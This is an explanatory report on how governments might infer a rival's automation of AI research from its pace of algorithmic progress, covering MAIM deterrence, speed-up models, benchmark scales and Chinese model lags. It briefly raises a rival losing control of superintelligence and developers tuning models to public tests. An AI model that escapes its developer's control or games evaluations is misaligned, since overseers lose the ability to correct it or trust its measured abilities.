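# Inferring a rival state's AI research automation from its pace of algorithmic progress

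## What an outside observer is trying to find out, and why

AI research automation means using AI systems to do AI research and engineering work that people used to do, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it, reading the results, and deciding what to try next. Frontier AI companies already use their own models for much of this work. Under full automation, progress would continue without any human work, and no company has reported reaching that point.

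A government may want to know how close a foreign AI programme is to automating AI research. Its analysts usually cannot enter the rival's labs, read the logs or question the staff. They have to rely on output-side indicators, which are signs in what a research programme produces or visibly does, such as its models' scores, release dates, papers and job advertisements. The answer matters most to the United States and China, which are watching each other.

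### Why a state would want to know

The best-known argument for caring about a rival's AI progress is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It predicts that a state which sees a rival bidding for dominance through AI will sabotage the project rather than wait for it to succeed. If the rival builds superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) and keeps control of it, other states are at its mercy, and if the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could escalate from espionage and covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks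 on data centres and missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Automated research matters to the argument because it is the most likely route to an abrupt lead. Hendrycks and colleagues call it an "intelligence recursion" and define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that existed when they wrote. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If a rival started that year level and continued at the old pace, it would finish nine years behind.

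Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates against an attack, which is hard to miss. MAIM requires a state to act earlier, based on its judgement of what stage a rival's research has reached, so it depends heavily on observation. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, therefore recommends that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and that they learn to distinguish a destabilising project from a data centre that merely serves consumers. Until inspections exist, states must rely on espionage and outward signs.

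*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the argument into three claims. Delaney gives about 70% to the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, 60% to China then taking action that sets American AI back by at least six months, and 60% to the United States then backing down. Multiplying these gives a roughly 25% chance that all three hold. Delaney supports the first claim partly by arguing that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice, but whether China would notice in time is the point in doubt.

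Even a government that isn't considering sabotage has reasons to monitor a rival's AI research automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The experts disagreed about how far automation would go, but they broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that it could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act in the outside world. The report calls this a potential "major strategic surprise" and suggests that the United States and its allies consider collecting intelligence on research automation inside foreign companies.

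### Missed threats and false alarms

Critics of MAIM soon attacked its dependence on observation. The fullest version of the objection is *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. It describes two errors. In a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American analysts mistakenly conclude that it is surging ahead. The United States responds with sabotage, and China retaliates. In a missed threat, American agencies fail to spot a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

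The essay gives four reasons to expect such errors. First, chips, compute and data centres are poor proxies for progress, because new algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much, as DeepSeek's cheap and unexpected R1 model showed in January 2025. Second, progress may come in spurts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. Third, development is spread across many labs and sites. Fourth, spying is itself provocative, because an agent who checks on a rival's progress can also steal it. The essay adds that a state near a breakthrough would have a strong incentive to spread false information understating its progress.

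A new algorithm, such as the missed architecture, leaves no trace in chip purchases or satellite pictures, but it should eventually show up in how capable a rival's models are for the compute that went into them. This is the main reason to watch model capabilities as well as inputs such as chips.

There is also a tradeoff between the two errors. A government that acts on weak evidence will seldom be taken by surprise but will sometimes attack a harmless project. Requiring stronger evidence makes such attacks less likely but increases the risk of surprise. More data would reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and there may be little of it if the rival is moving fast. The AI Frontiers essay warns of a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike on suspicion and so strikes first.

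Months earlier, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) had reached a similar verdict from deterrence theory. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI. The paper lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the development that triggers a response. A rival must have to cross the line to do what the deterring state wants to prevent, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. MIRI doubts that automated research meets these conditions. It argues that there is very little room for error by the time a rival has deployed AI systems capable of a recursion. A rival could also approach by "salami slicing", adding a little automation at a time so that no single step justifies a response. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate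 research, does not help much either, because general improvements in programming bring that ability with them and developers struggle to predict what their next model will do.

MIRI also considers the proposal circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need something like inspections to know when the threat applies. MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at something easier to monitor, such as chip manufacture or the concentration of compute in large data centres.

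Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They still treat recursion as a red line, and say disruption is warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is autonomously engineering the next generation. In response to the worry that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, they say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

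The reply is strongest on how ambiguity affects the rival's behaviour, since a vague threat can restrain a state that does not know where the line is. But vagueness does not help the analysts on the other side, who must still advise their own government on whether something has happened that calls for a response. On visibility, the reply mostly concedes the difficulty and says it applies more widely. It describes deterrence as starting with what each state can do alone and developing into verification later. Until then, a state must rely mostly on outside observation. The estimate of months to years also matters a great deal, because two years would be long enough to see several generations of models, while two months might be too short to see any.

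### Degrees of automation

Much of the argument over red lines depends on what "automated" means. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from using AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every part of the work. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, breaks the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Above the bottom of the scale, the ratings fall into three broad degrees of automation.

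| Rating | Who does the work | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | People; AI adds nothing, or helps now and then with look-ups and polishing | Little or none |
| 2–3 | People direct; AI speeds up parts of the task or does large pieces under close guidance | Assistance |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a general request; people supervise, correct and approve | AI-led work under supervision |
| 5 | AI, from end to end, with little or no human involvement | Full automation, if true of every task that progress requires |

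The red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind is at the bottom of this table, and it depends on the scale of automation as well as its degree. Thousands of agents running the whole research programme would cross it, but a single agent that finishes one experiment unaided would not.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has rated its own work on Epoch AI's scale. It published the results in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the figures. The company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July internal records. Claude examined how staff had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. In August Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.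 More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" (3) or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous. So a leading lab can greatly increase its supervised automation in half a year and still not reach full autonomy.

The step from 4 to 5 is hard for an observer abroad to detect because it removes the person who supervises and approves, and nobody outside the building can see that person. The observer might see a change of pace if human review had been slowing the work. There is also no agreed figure to look for. *Superintelligence Strategy* names an activity but gives no measurement for it, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the metrics Chan and colleagues propose for use inside companies have no clear cut-off for excessive automation.

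Even analysts with extensive access to a company can remain unsure how much AI is speeding up its research, and a foreign analyst has far less access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this question at Anthropic with a high level of access to the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

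### Measuring the pace of progress

AI models improve for two broad reasons. Developers spend more training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model, and they find better methods and data. Algorithmic progress is the second of these: improvement that lets a given capability be reached with less training compute. It is the part that automated researchers should speed up most directly, since they can write better training code at once but cannot conjure up a chip factory. Effective compute combines the two:

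effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained from better algorithms

Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 units of compute, and the model scores 150 on a capability index, a scale fitted statistically to results on many benchmarks. A year later, better methods let the lab reach 150 with only 25 units, so its algorithmic progress over the year is fourfold. The lab then uses those methods to train a larger model with 300 units. Last year's methods would have needed 300 × 4 = 1,200 units to do the same, so the larger model has 1,200 units of effective compute. That is twelve times the first model's compute, of which a factor of three comes from more compute and a factor of four from better algorithms. The larger model scores 165, higher than any model before it.

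Meanwhile a lab in a rival country, which had nothing comparable a year ago, reaches 150 with only 20 units. That is a fivefold reduction from the original 100, compared with the leader's fourfold. But the leader's score of 165 is frontier progress, a capability reached for the first time. The rival's 150 is catch-up progress, in which a lab uses less compute to reach a capability that another lab already has. The rival knew that the score was attainable, and it may have learned from the leader's papers and products how to get there. Its larger reduction therefore doesn't show that its research is moving faster.

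Companies can measure their own algorithmic efficiency directly. Toner and colleagues explain that some have begun to track how much compute they need to reach a fixed training loss, a measure of a model's error during training. In the example, an outsider without these records would have to infer the twelvefold growth in effective compute from public scores, estimate the threefold growth in training compute from chips and power, and divide the first by the second to estimate algorithmic progress. Any error in estimating the rival's chips would therefore also distort the estimate of its algorithmic progress.

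### Signs visible from outside

Capability gains that outpace compute are the most direct of the four output-side indicators, because they reflect algorithmic progress, which automation should speed up. A lab whose research has sped up may also release new models more often. Research output per researcher should rise if AI does more of the work behind each paper. Hiring may shift too, for instance if a company lays off junior engineers while still recruiting senior scientists. Chan and colleagues think third parties could feasibly use public sources to estimate researcher headcount and how a lab divides its compute between uses. They also warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, and recommend using several with different weaknesses.

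CSET's report separates these signs into leading indicators, which can change before automation takes hold, and trailing ones, which change afterwards. Benchmarks of research skill may be leading indicators, because a model must be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. The report ranks these skills from software engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting the direction of a research programme. As of January 2026, it identified no benchmarks for the top two levels, and it warned that evidence of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation.

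A leading indicator can show that a rival's models are able to automate research, but not that the rival is using them to do so or that its research has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point about public benchmarks, arguing that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development and that this requires evidence from inside the developer.

The four output-side indicators are attractive because they reflect real use, but they mostly trail it, since they change only once that use has had consequences. Hiring may be especially slow. Toner and colleagues point out that if automation came quickly, a company could sideline its researchers well before its hiring and firing patterns changed. Releases can even suggest the opposite of what is happening, because a company that benefits from automated research has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer. Its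 public releases might then slow down while its research speeds up.

### Three questions, in order

An analyst using these indicators first has to ask whether the rival's pace of progress has changed, because a claim that automation has put the rival ahead depends on its progress having sped up. A steady pace would not rule out extensive automation. Experts at the CSET workshop disagreed on whether more automation would make progress accelerate or level off, and a lab might automate much of its research without progressing much faster.

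If the pace of algorithmic progress has changed, the observer needs to find out whether automation is the cause. More chips, a clever idea from a human researcher or lessons taken from a competitor can all make a programme look faster. Attributing the change to automation before ruling these out could raise a false alarm.

The last question is how old the evidence is. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so a jump in public scores reflects the state of a lab some time earlier. An analyst could correctly identify a change and its cause and still have an out-of-date picture of the programme. A lag of a few months is tolerable if a recursion takes years, but if it takes months, the proof may arrive too late for a response.

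## How automation should change the pace of progress

To infer automation from the pace of progress, an analyst first has to work out how much faster research should go if AI does a given share of it. The simplest answer comes from computer science and considers only the work that people still do.

### The work left to people

Amdahl's law gives the gain to a whole process when only part of it speeds up:

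S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/a)

Here f is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by how long that work took before, a is how many times faster AI does it, and S is how many times faster the whole project goes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on coding. If AI does the coding instantly, the project takes 50 days, which is twice as fast (f = 0.5, a unlimited, S = 2). If AI takes over 90 days' worth of work and does it ten times faster, that part takes 9 days and the human part still takes 10, so S is about 5.3. The project would still take 10 days if AI did its part instantly.

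The last tasks AI takes over therefore affect the pace most. Automating the first half of the work can at most double the pace, while going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives an example in which AIs work 100 times as fast as people but progress speeds up only tenfold. That would fit the formula if one eleventh of the work still went at the old speed, for instance because experiments take time to run.

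For the same reason, a large gain on one task is weak evidence about research as a whole. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Starting from that figure, Thomas Kwa infers in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* only that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice a lab can sometimes use plentiful automated work to make up for scarce human work, say by running twenty variants of an experiment when nobody has time to choose the best one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With unlimited AI labour, the ceiling on research becomes

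S = (1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI, and automating half the tasks can at most double the pace of research. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about a sixfold speed-up. That value comes from a model of automation across the economy rather than from observing AI researchers, so an analyst who knew exactly how much of a rival's research was automated could still be wrong about the speed-up by a factor of three.

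### Compute as a second input

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a lab suddenly had ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips, the researchers would have to share those chips.

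Economists describe this kind of situation with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. The Cobb-Douglas function is a common choice:

research output = labour^s × compute^(1 − s)

The exponent s is the labour share. If s is 0.5, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output (10^0.5), and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the output. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but output has no upper limit.

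There is a ceiling if labour and compute are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a more general formula:

research output = (0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The further ρ falls below zero, the more a fixed stock of chips limits research. The table shows the pace of research relative to today when labour grows but compute stays fixed.

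| Labour and compute | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| Weak complements (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Stronger complements (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The four cases are close together in the first column. An observer who saw a rival's research speed up two- or threefold could not tell whether that research was near its ceiling or had no ceiling. The differences become obvious only after a huge increase in labour, and the observer would want to know before then.

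Nobody has a reliable value of ρ for AI research. Researchers at Epoch AI once used an estimate from American manufacturing equivalent to −0.4, which would cap progress at roughly six times today's pace. Forethought's note argues that this is too pessimistic. The manufacturing data come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The data also cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. And when algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments, so the input that was assumed to be fixed grows. The note puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0 but says a tighter limit is possible.

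A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that the ceiling depends on the starting point. If a single slow researcher had all of a modern lab's chips, the same formula would imply that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could speed up the research only about fourfold, yet real labs already move much more than four times as fast as that researcher would. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that today's labs are far below theirs.

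The most direct evidence comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether companies replaced staff with chips as chips became cheaper relative to salaries, which would show that the two are substitutes. Using raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that compute does not impose a hard limit. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. On that measure, adding researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing.

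The two results depend on whether research needs experiments that grow with the biggest models. Forethought's note argues that it doesn't, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a decade and algorithmic progress has not slowed. The estimates are fragile because they rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the ratio of research compute to training compute was fixed and the same for every company.

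AI could also loosen the compute limit by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (2026) tests AI systems against human experts on this skill, often called research taste, and expresses the result as a compute multiplier, the factor by which good choices increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. Since a recent break in the trend, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with every 15.7 points before. The tests use a single chip and give quick, clear results, which makes them much easier than choosing experiments at frontier-lab scale.

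At the sceptical extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. They chose it partly for simplicity but also consider it plausible. If it were right, a lab could automate all its research without changing the pace of progress.

Compute can also limit progress at a later stage, because some better methods help only in very large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats this as a second possible bottleneck, although it calls the evidence shaky. If so, automated researchers might discover excellent algorithms that make little difference until the lab has enough chips to use them. Outsiders would see the improvement when the data centre opened, and it would look like the result of more compute.

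### Harder ideas and the feedback loop

The calculations so far give a one-time rise in pace. But AI that does research produces better AI, which can do more research, so the pace could keep rising. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to show how the two opposing effects combine. A lab has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the lab can run its AI twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months and progress accelerates. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling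 needs less than twice as much research as the last.

Economists use r, the returns to research, to measure how many times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Once AI does all the research and chips are fixed, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Successive doublings therefore get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

Progress can start fast even when r is low. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when full automation arrives. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. An outsider watching the first few months might reasonably conclude that an explosion had begun.

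Estimates of r come mostly from comparing how fast algorithms improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind them grew. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, enough for the pace to increase tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. Forethought's central range, 0.5 to 2, extends lower because it allows for the possibility that past progress depended on growing compute, which its scenario holds fixed. Training runs could also slow the increase, since they can take three months or more and automated researchers may have to wait for them to finish.

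In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration needs two kinds of improvement at once. AI has to become able to do more of the tasks, or the remaining human work will limit the pace of progress. It also has to do more work per chip, or the lab will spread the same amount of AI labour over a longer list of tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, which Tadepalli estimates at 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, only just above the threshold. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since the simulations reflect only the spread of the published evidence. Nearly half the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient to run.

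In this model, the human share of the work never reaches zero, but progress still accelerates if that share shrinks fast enough. Even full automation would not guarantee acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues stress, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck can outweigh the feedback. This is a problem for a government whose red line is full automation, because a rival could cross the line without its progress accelerating, or its progress could start accelerating before it crossed.

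### Where the loop stands now

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly academic economists, try to measure the loop as it exists today. They split it into three links and multiply them:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

If the lab adds no chips or people, progress slows when the product is below 1, continues at a constant exponential rate when it is exactly 1, and accelerates when it is above 1.

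They put the first link at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Progress then becomes self-sustaining if the second link is at least 1/6.5, meaning that each extra point on the index makes AI research at least about 15% more productive.

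The recent productivity gain per point appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, as the engineers reported in a survey, the gain would average about 9% per point, and the economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The economists also think the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate the gain from each new point.

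The authors call this calibration very rough. In a July 2026 summary of the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One of those possibilities is a growth spurt. AI is likely to help more with some algorithms than others, especially where a computer can check quickly whether a change worked. Suppose the cost of training a model is divided equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to cost almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to algorithms instead of researchers' time. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can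 become at most twice as efficient. In either case, progress could accelerate for a while and then return to its earlier pace without anyone having slowed it down.

Automation can also produce a lasting increase in pace without any explosion. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, a tool from Forethought, estimates how large the increase would be after full automation if compute kept growing at its present rate. The calculator uses five main inputs:

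| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g_L | Growth rate of human AI researchers today |
| g_C | Growth rate of compute, and so of the number of AI researchers a lab can run |
| γ | How strongly extra training compute makes each AI researcher more productive |
| α | Labour's share in software research |
| r_cog | Strength of the feedback from better AI to more research |

After automation, the research workforce grows with the supply of chips and no longer depends on hiring, and better software feeds back into more research. Below r_cog = 1, the gain from this feedback is proportional to 1/(1 − r_cog), a factor that is 2 at r_cog = 0.5 and 5 at r_cog = 0.8. When r_cog is close to 1, a small error in its value therefore causes a large error in the estimated gain.

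Davidson's quick best guess was that software would progress 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3). An observer who looks only at capability scores would see the 2.1-fold speedup. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would likewise raise the overall pace by only 50%.

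### Four scenarios and their trend lines

The workshop report by Toner and colleagues describes four ways automation could proceed. The table adds how each would probably look to an observer abroad.

| Scenario | Inside the lab | Trend in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more of the work, and faster progress soon removes each bottleneck | The slope keeps rising |
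| Fizzle | AI takes over more of the work, but each improvement does too little to drive the next | The slope may rise at first, then flattens |
| Amdahl's law | AI takes over some kinds of work, and people remain the bottleneck in others | The slope rises once and stays there, or hardly changes |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do | The slope may become steep, with people still central |

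The first three scenarios can all begin with the same modest rise. In the explosion scenario, AI might initially add about 20% to productivity, before the gain grows to 10 times, 100 times and then 1,000 times. A fizzle could start with the same 20% gain. The expanding pie poses a different problem, because the trend could be steep enough to alarm a rival even though the lab was nowhere near full automation.

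More data may not settle the matter in time. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could each explain away evidence against their view. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress saw a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. A lab may have seen no bottleneck because none exists or because it hasn't reached one yet.

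### From pace back to automation

An analyst who sees a rival's algorithmic progress double has to work backwards from pace to automation, and more than one level of automation fits the same pace. In a lab where AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest, automating 50% of the work doubles the pace if compute does not matter. With a Cobb-Douglas function and a labour share of 0.5, the lab has to quadruple its effective labour, which means automating 75%. At ρ = −0.4, it has to automate about 81%. At ρ = −1, the pace approaches double only as automation becomes total and AI labour becomes unlimited.

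Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in Chan and colleagues' paper on measuring automation, sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of pace, with two years of 2018–2024 progress fitted into one. That threshold is sensible for a danger that comes from speed, but it could mislead as a test for full automation. A lab might reach it with half its work automated, or never reach it even with all its work automated.

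Larger changes in pace narrow the range of plausible automation levels. Under Amdahl's law, a speed-up of S requires AI to have taken over at least 1 − 1/S of the work, so a tenfold speed-up implies at least 90%. Limited compute would raise that minimum. Tadepalli's more flexible assumption about tasks would lower it to about 59%, still most of the research. If an analyst could establish that algorithmic progress had sped up tenfold and rule out other causes, that would be strong evidence of extensive automation. A steady pace is much weaker evidence that a rival has automated little, because a chip shortage could keep the pace steady at almost any level of automation.

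The apparent pace of progress also depends on which abilities the analyst measures. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones useful across the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow abilities, which could accelerate in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while other skills improved at their usual rate. A broad capability index would understate that acceleration, and an index made up mostly of programming tests could make it look more general than it was.

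## Measuring how far capability gains outrun compute

An outsider can estimate a rival's algorithmic progress in three steps: measure how much the rival's models have improved, estimate how much compute went into training them, and subtract the improvement that the extra compute alone would have produced. The remainder, called the residual, reflects better algorithms and data, but it also includes any errors from the first two steps.

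### Putting many tests on one scale

No single benchmark lasts long enough to track progress over several years. At first nearly every model fails it, and a year or two later nearly every new model passes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one long series with a single equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and an α of 4, GPT-4 (capability 1.60 in the paper) would score about 12% and GPT-5 (capability 2.65) about 90%.

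The paper fits the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but models from the years between them share benchmarks with both, so an analyst can place all of them on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with different units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one unit in the paper equal to about 24 points on the index.

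Treating ability as a single number is a useful simplification. The number predicts the length of task a model can complete, as METR measures it, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). But labs specialise, so a lab's position on the index depends partly on which benchmarks go into it. For example, Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while some Gemini models did the opposite.

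### Running the rival's models

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model and test it however they like, so a foreign government does not have to rely on the developer's own scores.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). It ran the model on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that the set-up worked. It chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. Two were held out, meaning that their questions are not public.

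V4 looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 came close to the American models on well-known public tests but fell far behind on the two held-out tests and on a set of hacking challenges.

| Benchmark | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
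|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models for well-known tests, or that the questions leak into the training data. Another is that the private tests happen to demand skills in which these models are weaker. Either way, an analyst who relies on published scores will probably think a rival is closer than it is.

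Outsiders can learn much less from open weights about how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Some Chinese flagship models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are available only as an online service, and a lab may have stronger models it has not released.

### How a change of tests moved Kimi's rank

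The choice of tests matters a lot even when one independent tester does all the scoring. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in October 2026, ranked fourth in the world with 55 points on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index by dropping three tests, adding two and upgrading three others, so that 60% of the index rested on private questions or held-out answers. Kimi's score fell to 46 although the model had not changed, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12.

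By early December Kimi was twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, 祁 (2026) argues that the old tests had partly hidden a real weakness in complex programming and long autonomous tasks, which the revised tests exposed. That is plausible, but the revision explains only part of the fall in rank. American companies also released stronger models in November, and the gap to the leader grew from 12 points to 18 after the revision.

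An analyst who put the 55 and the 46 in the same series would conclude that Moonshot's models had regressed. A smaller revision could do more damage because it would go unnoticed and look like a change in the trend. To track a rival over time, the analyst has to score old and new models on the same scale. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for this purpose on the day it revised its main index.

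### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Published estimates of China's lag range from about three to eight months, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI and CAISI compare Chinese models with American ones. Others compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is similar in practice because the best open-weight models are usually Chinese. Mozilla uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only cybersecurity. The most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses the Progress Index and measures the lag from the day a closed model first reached the same score.

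| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
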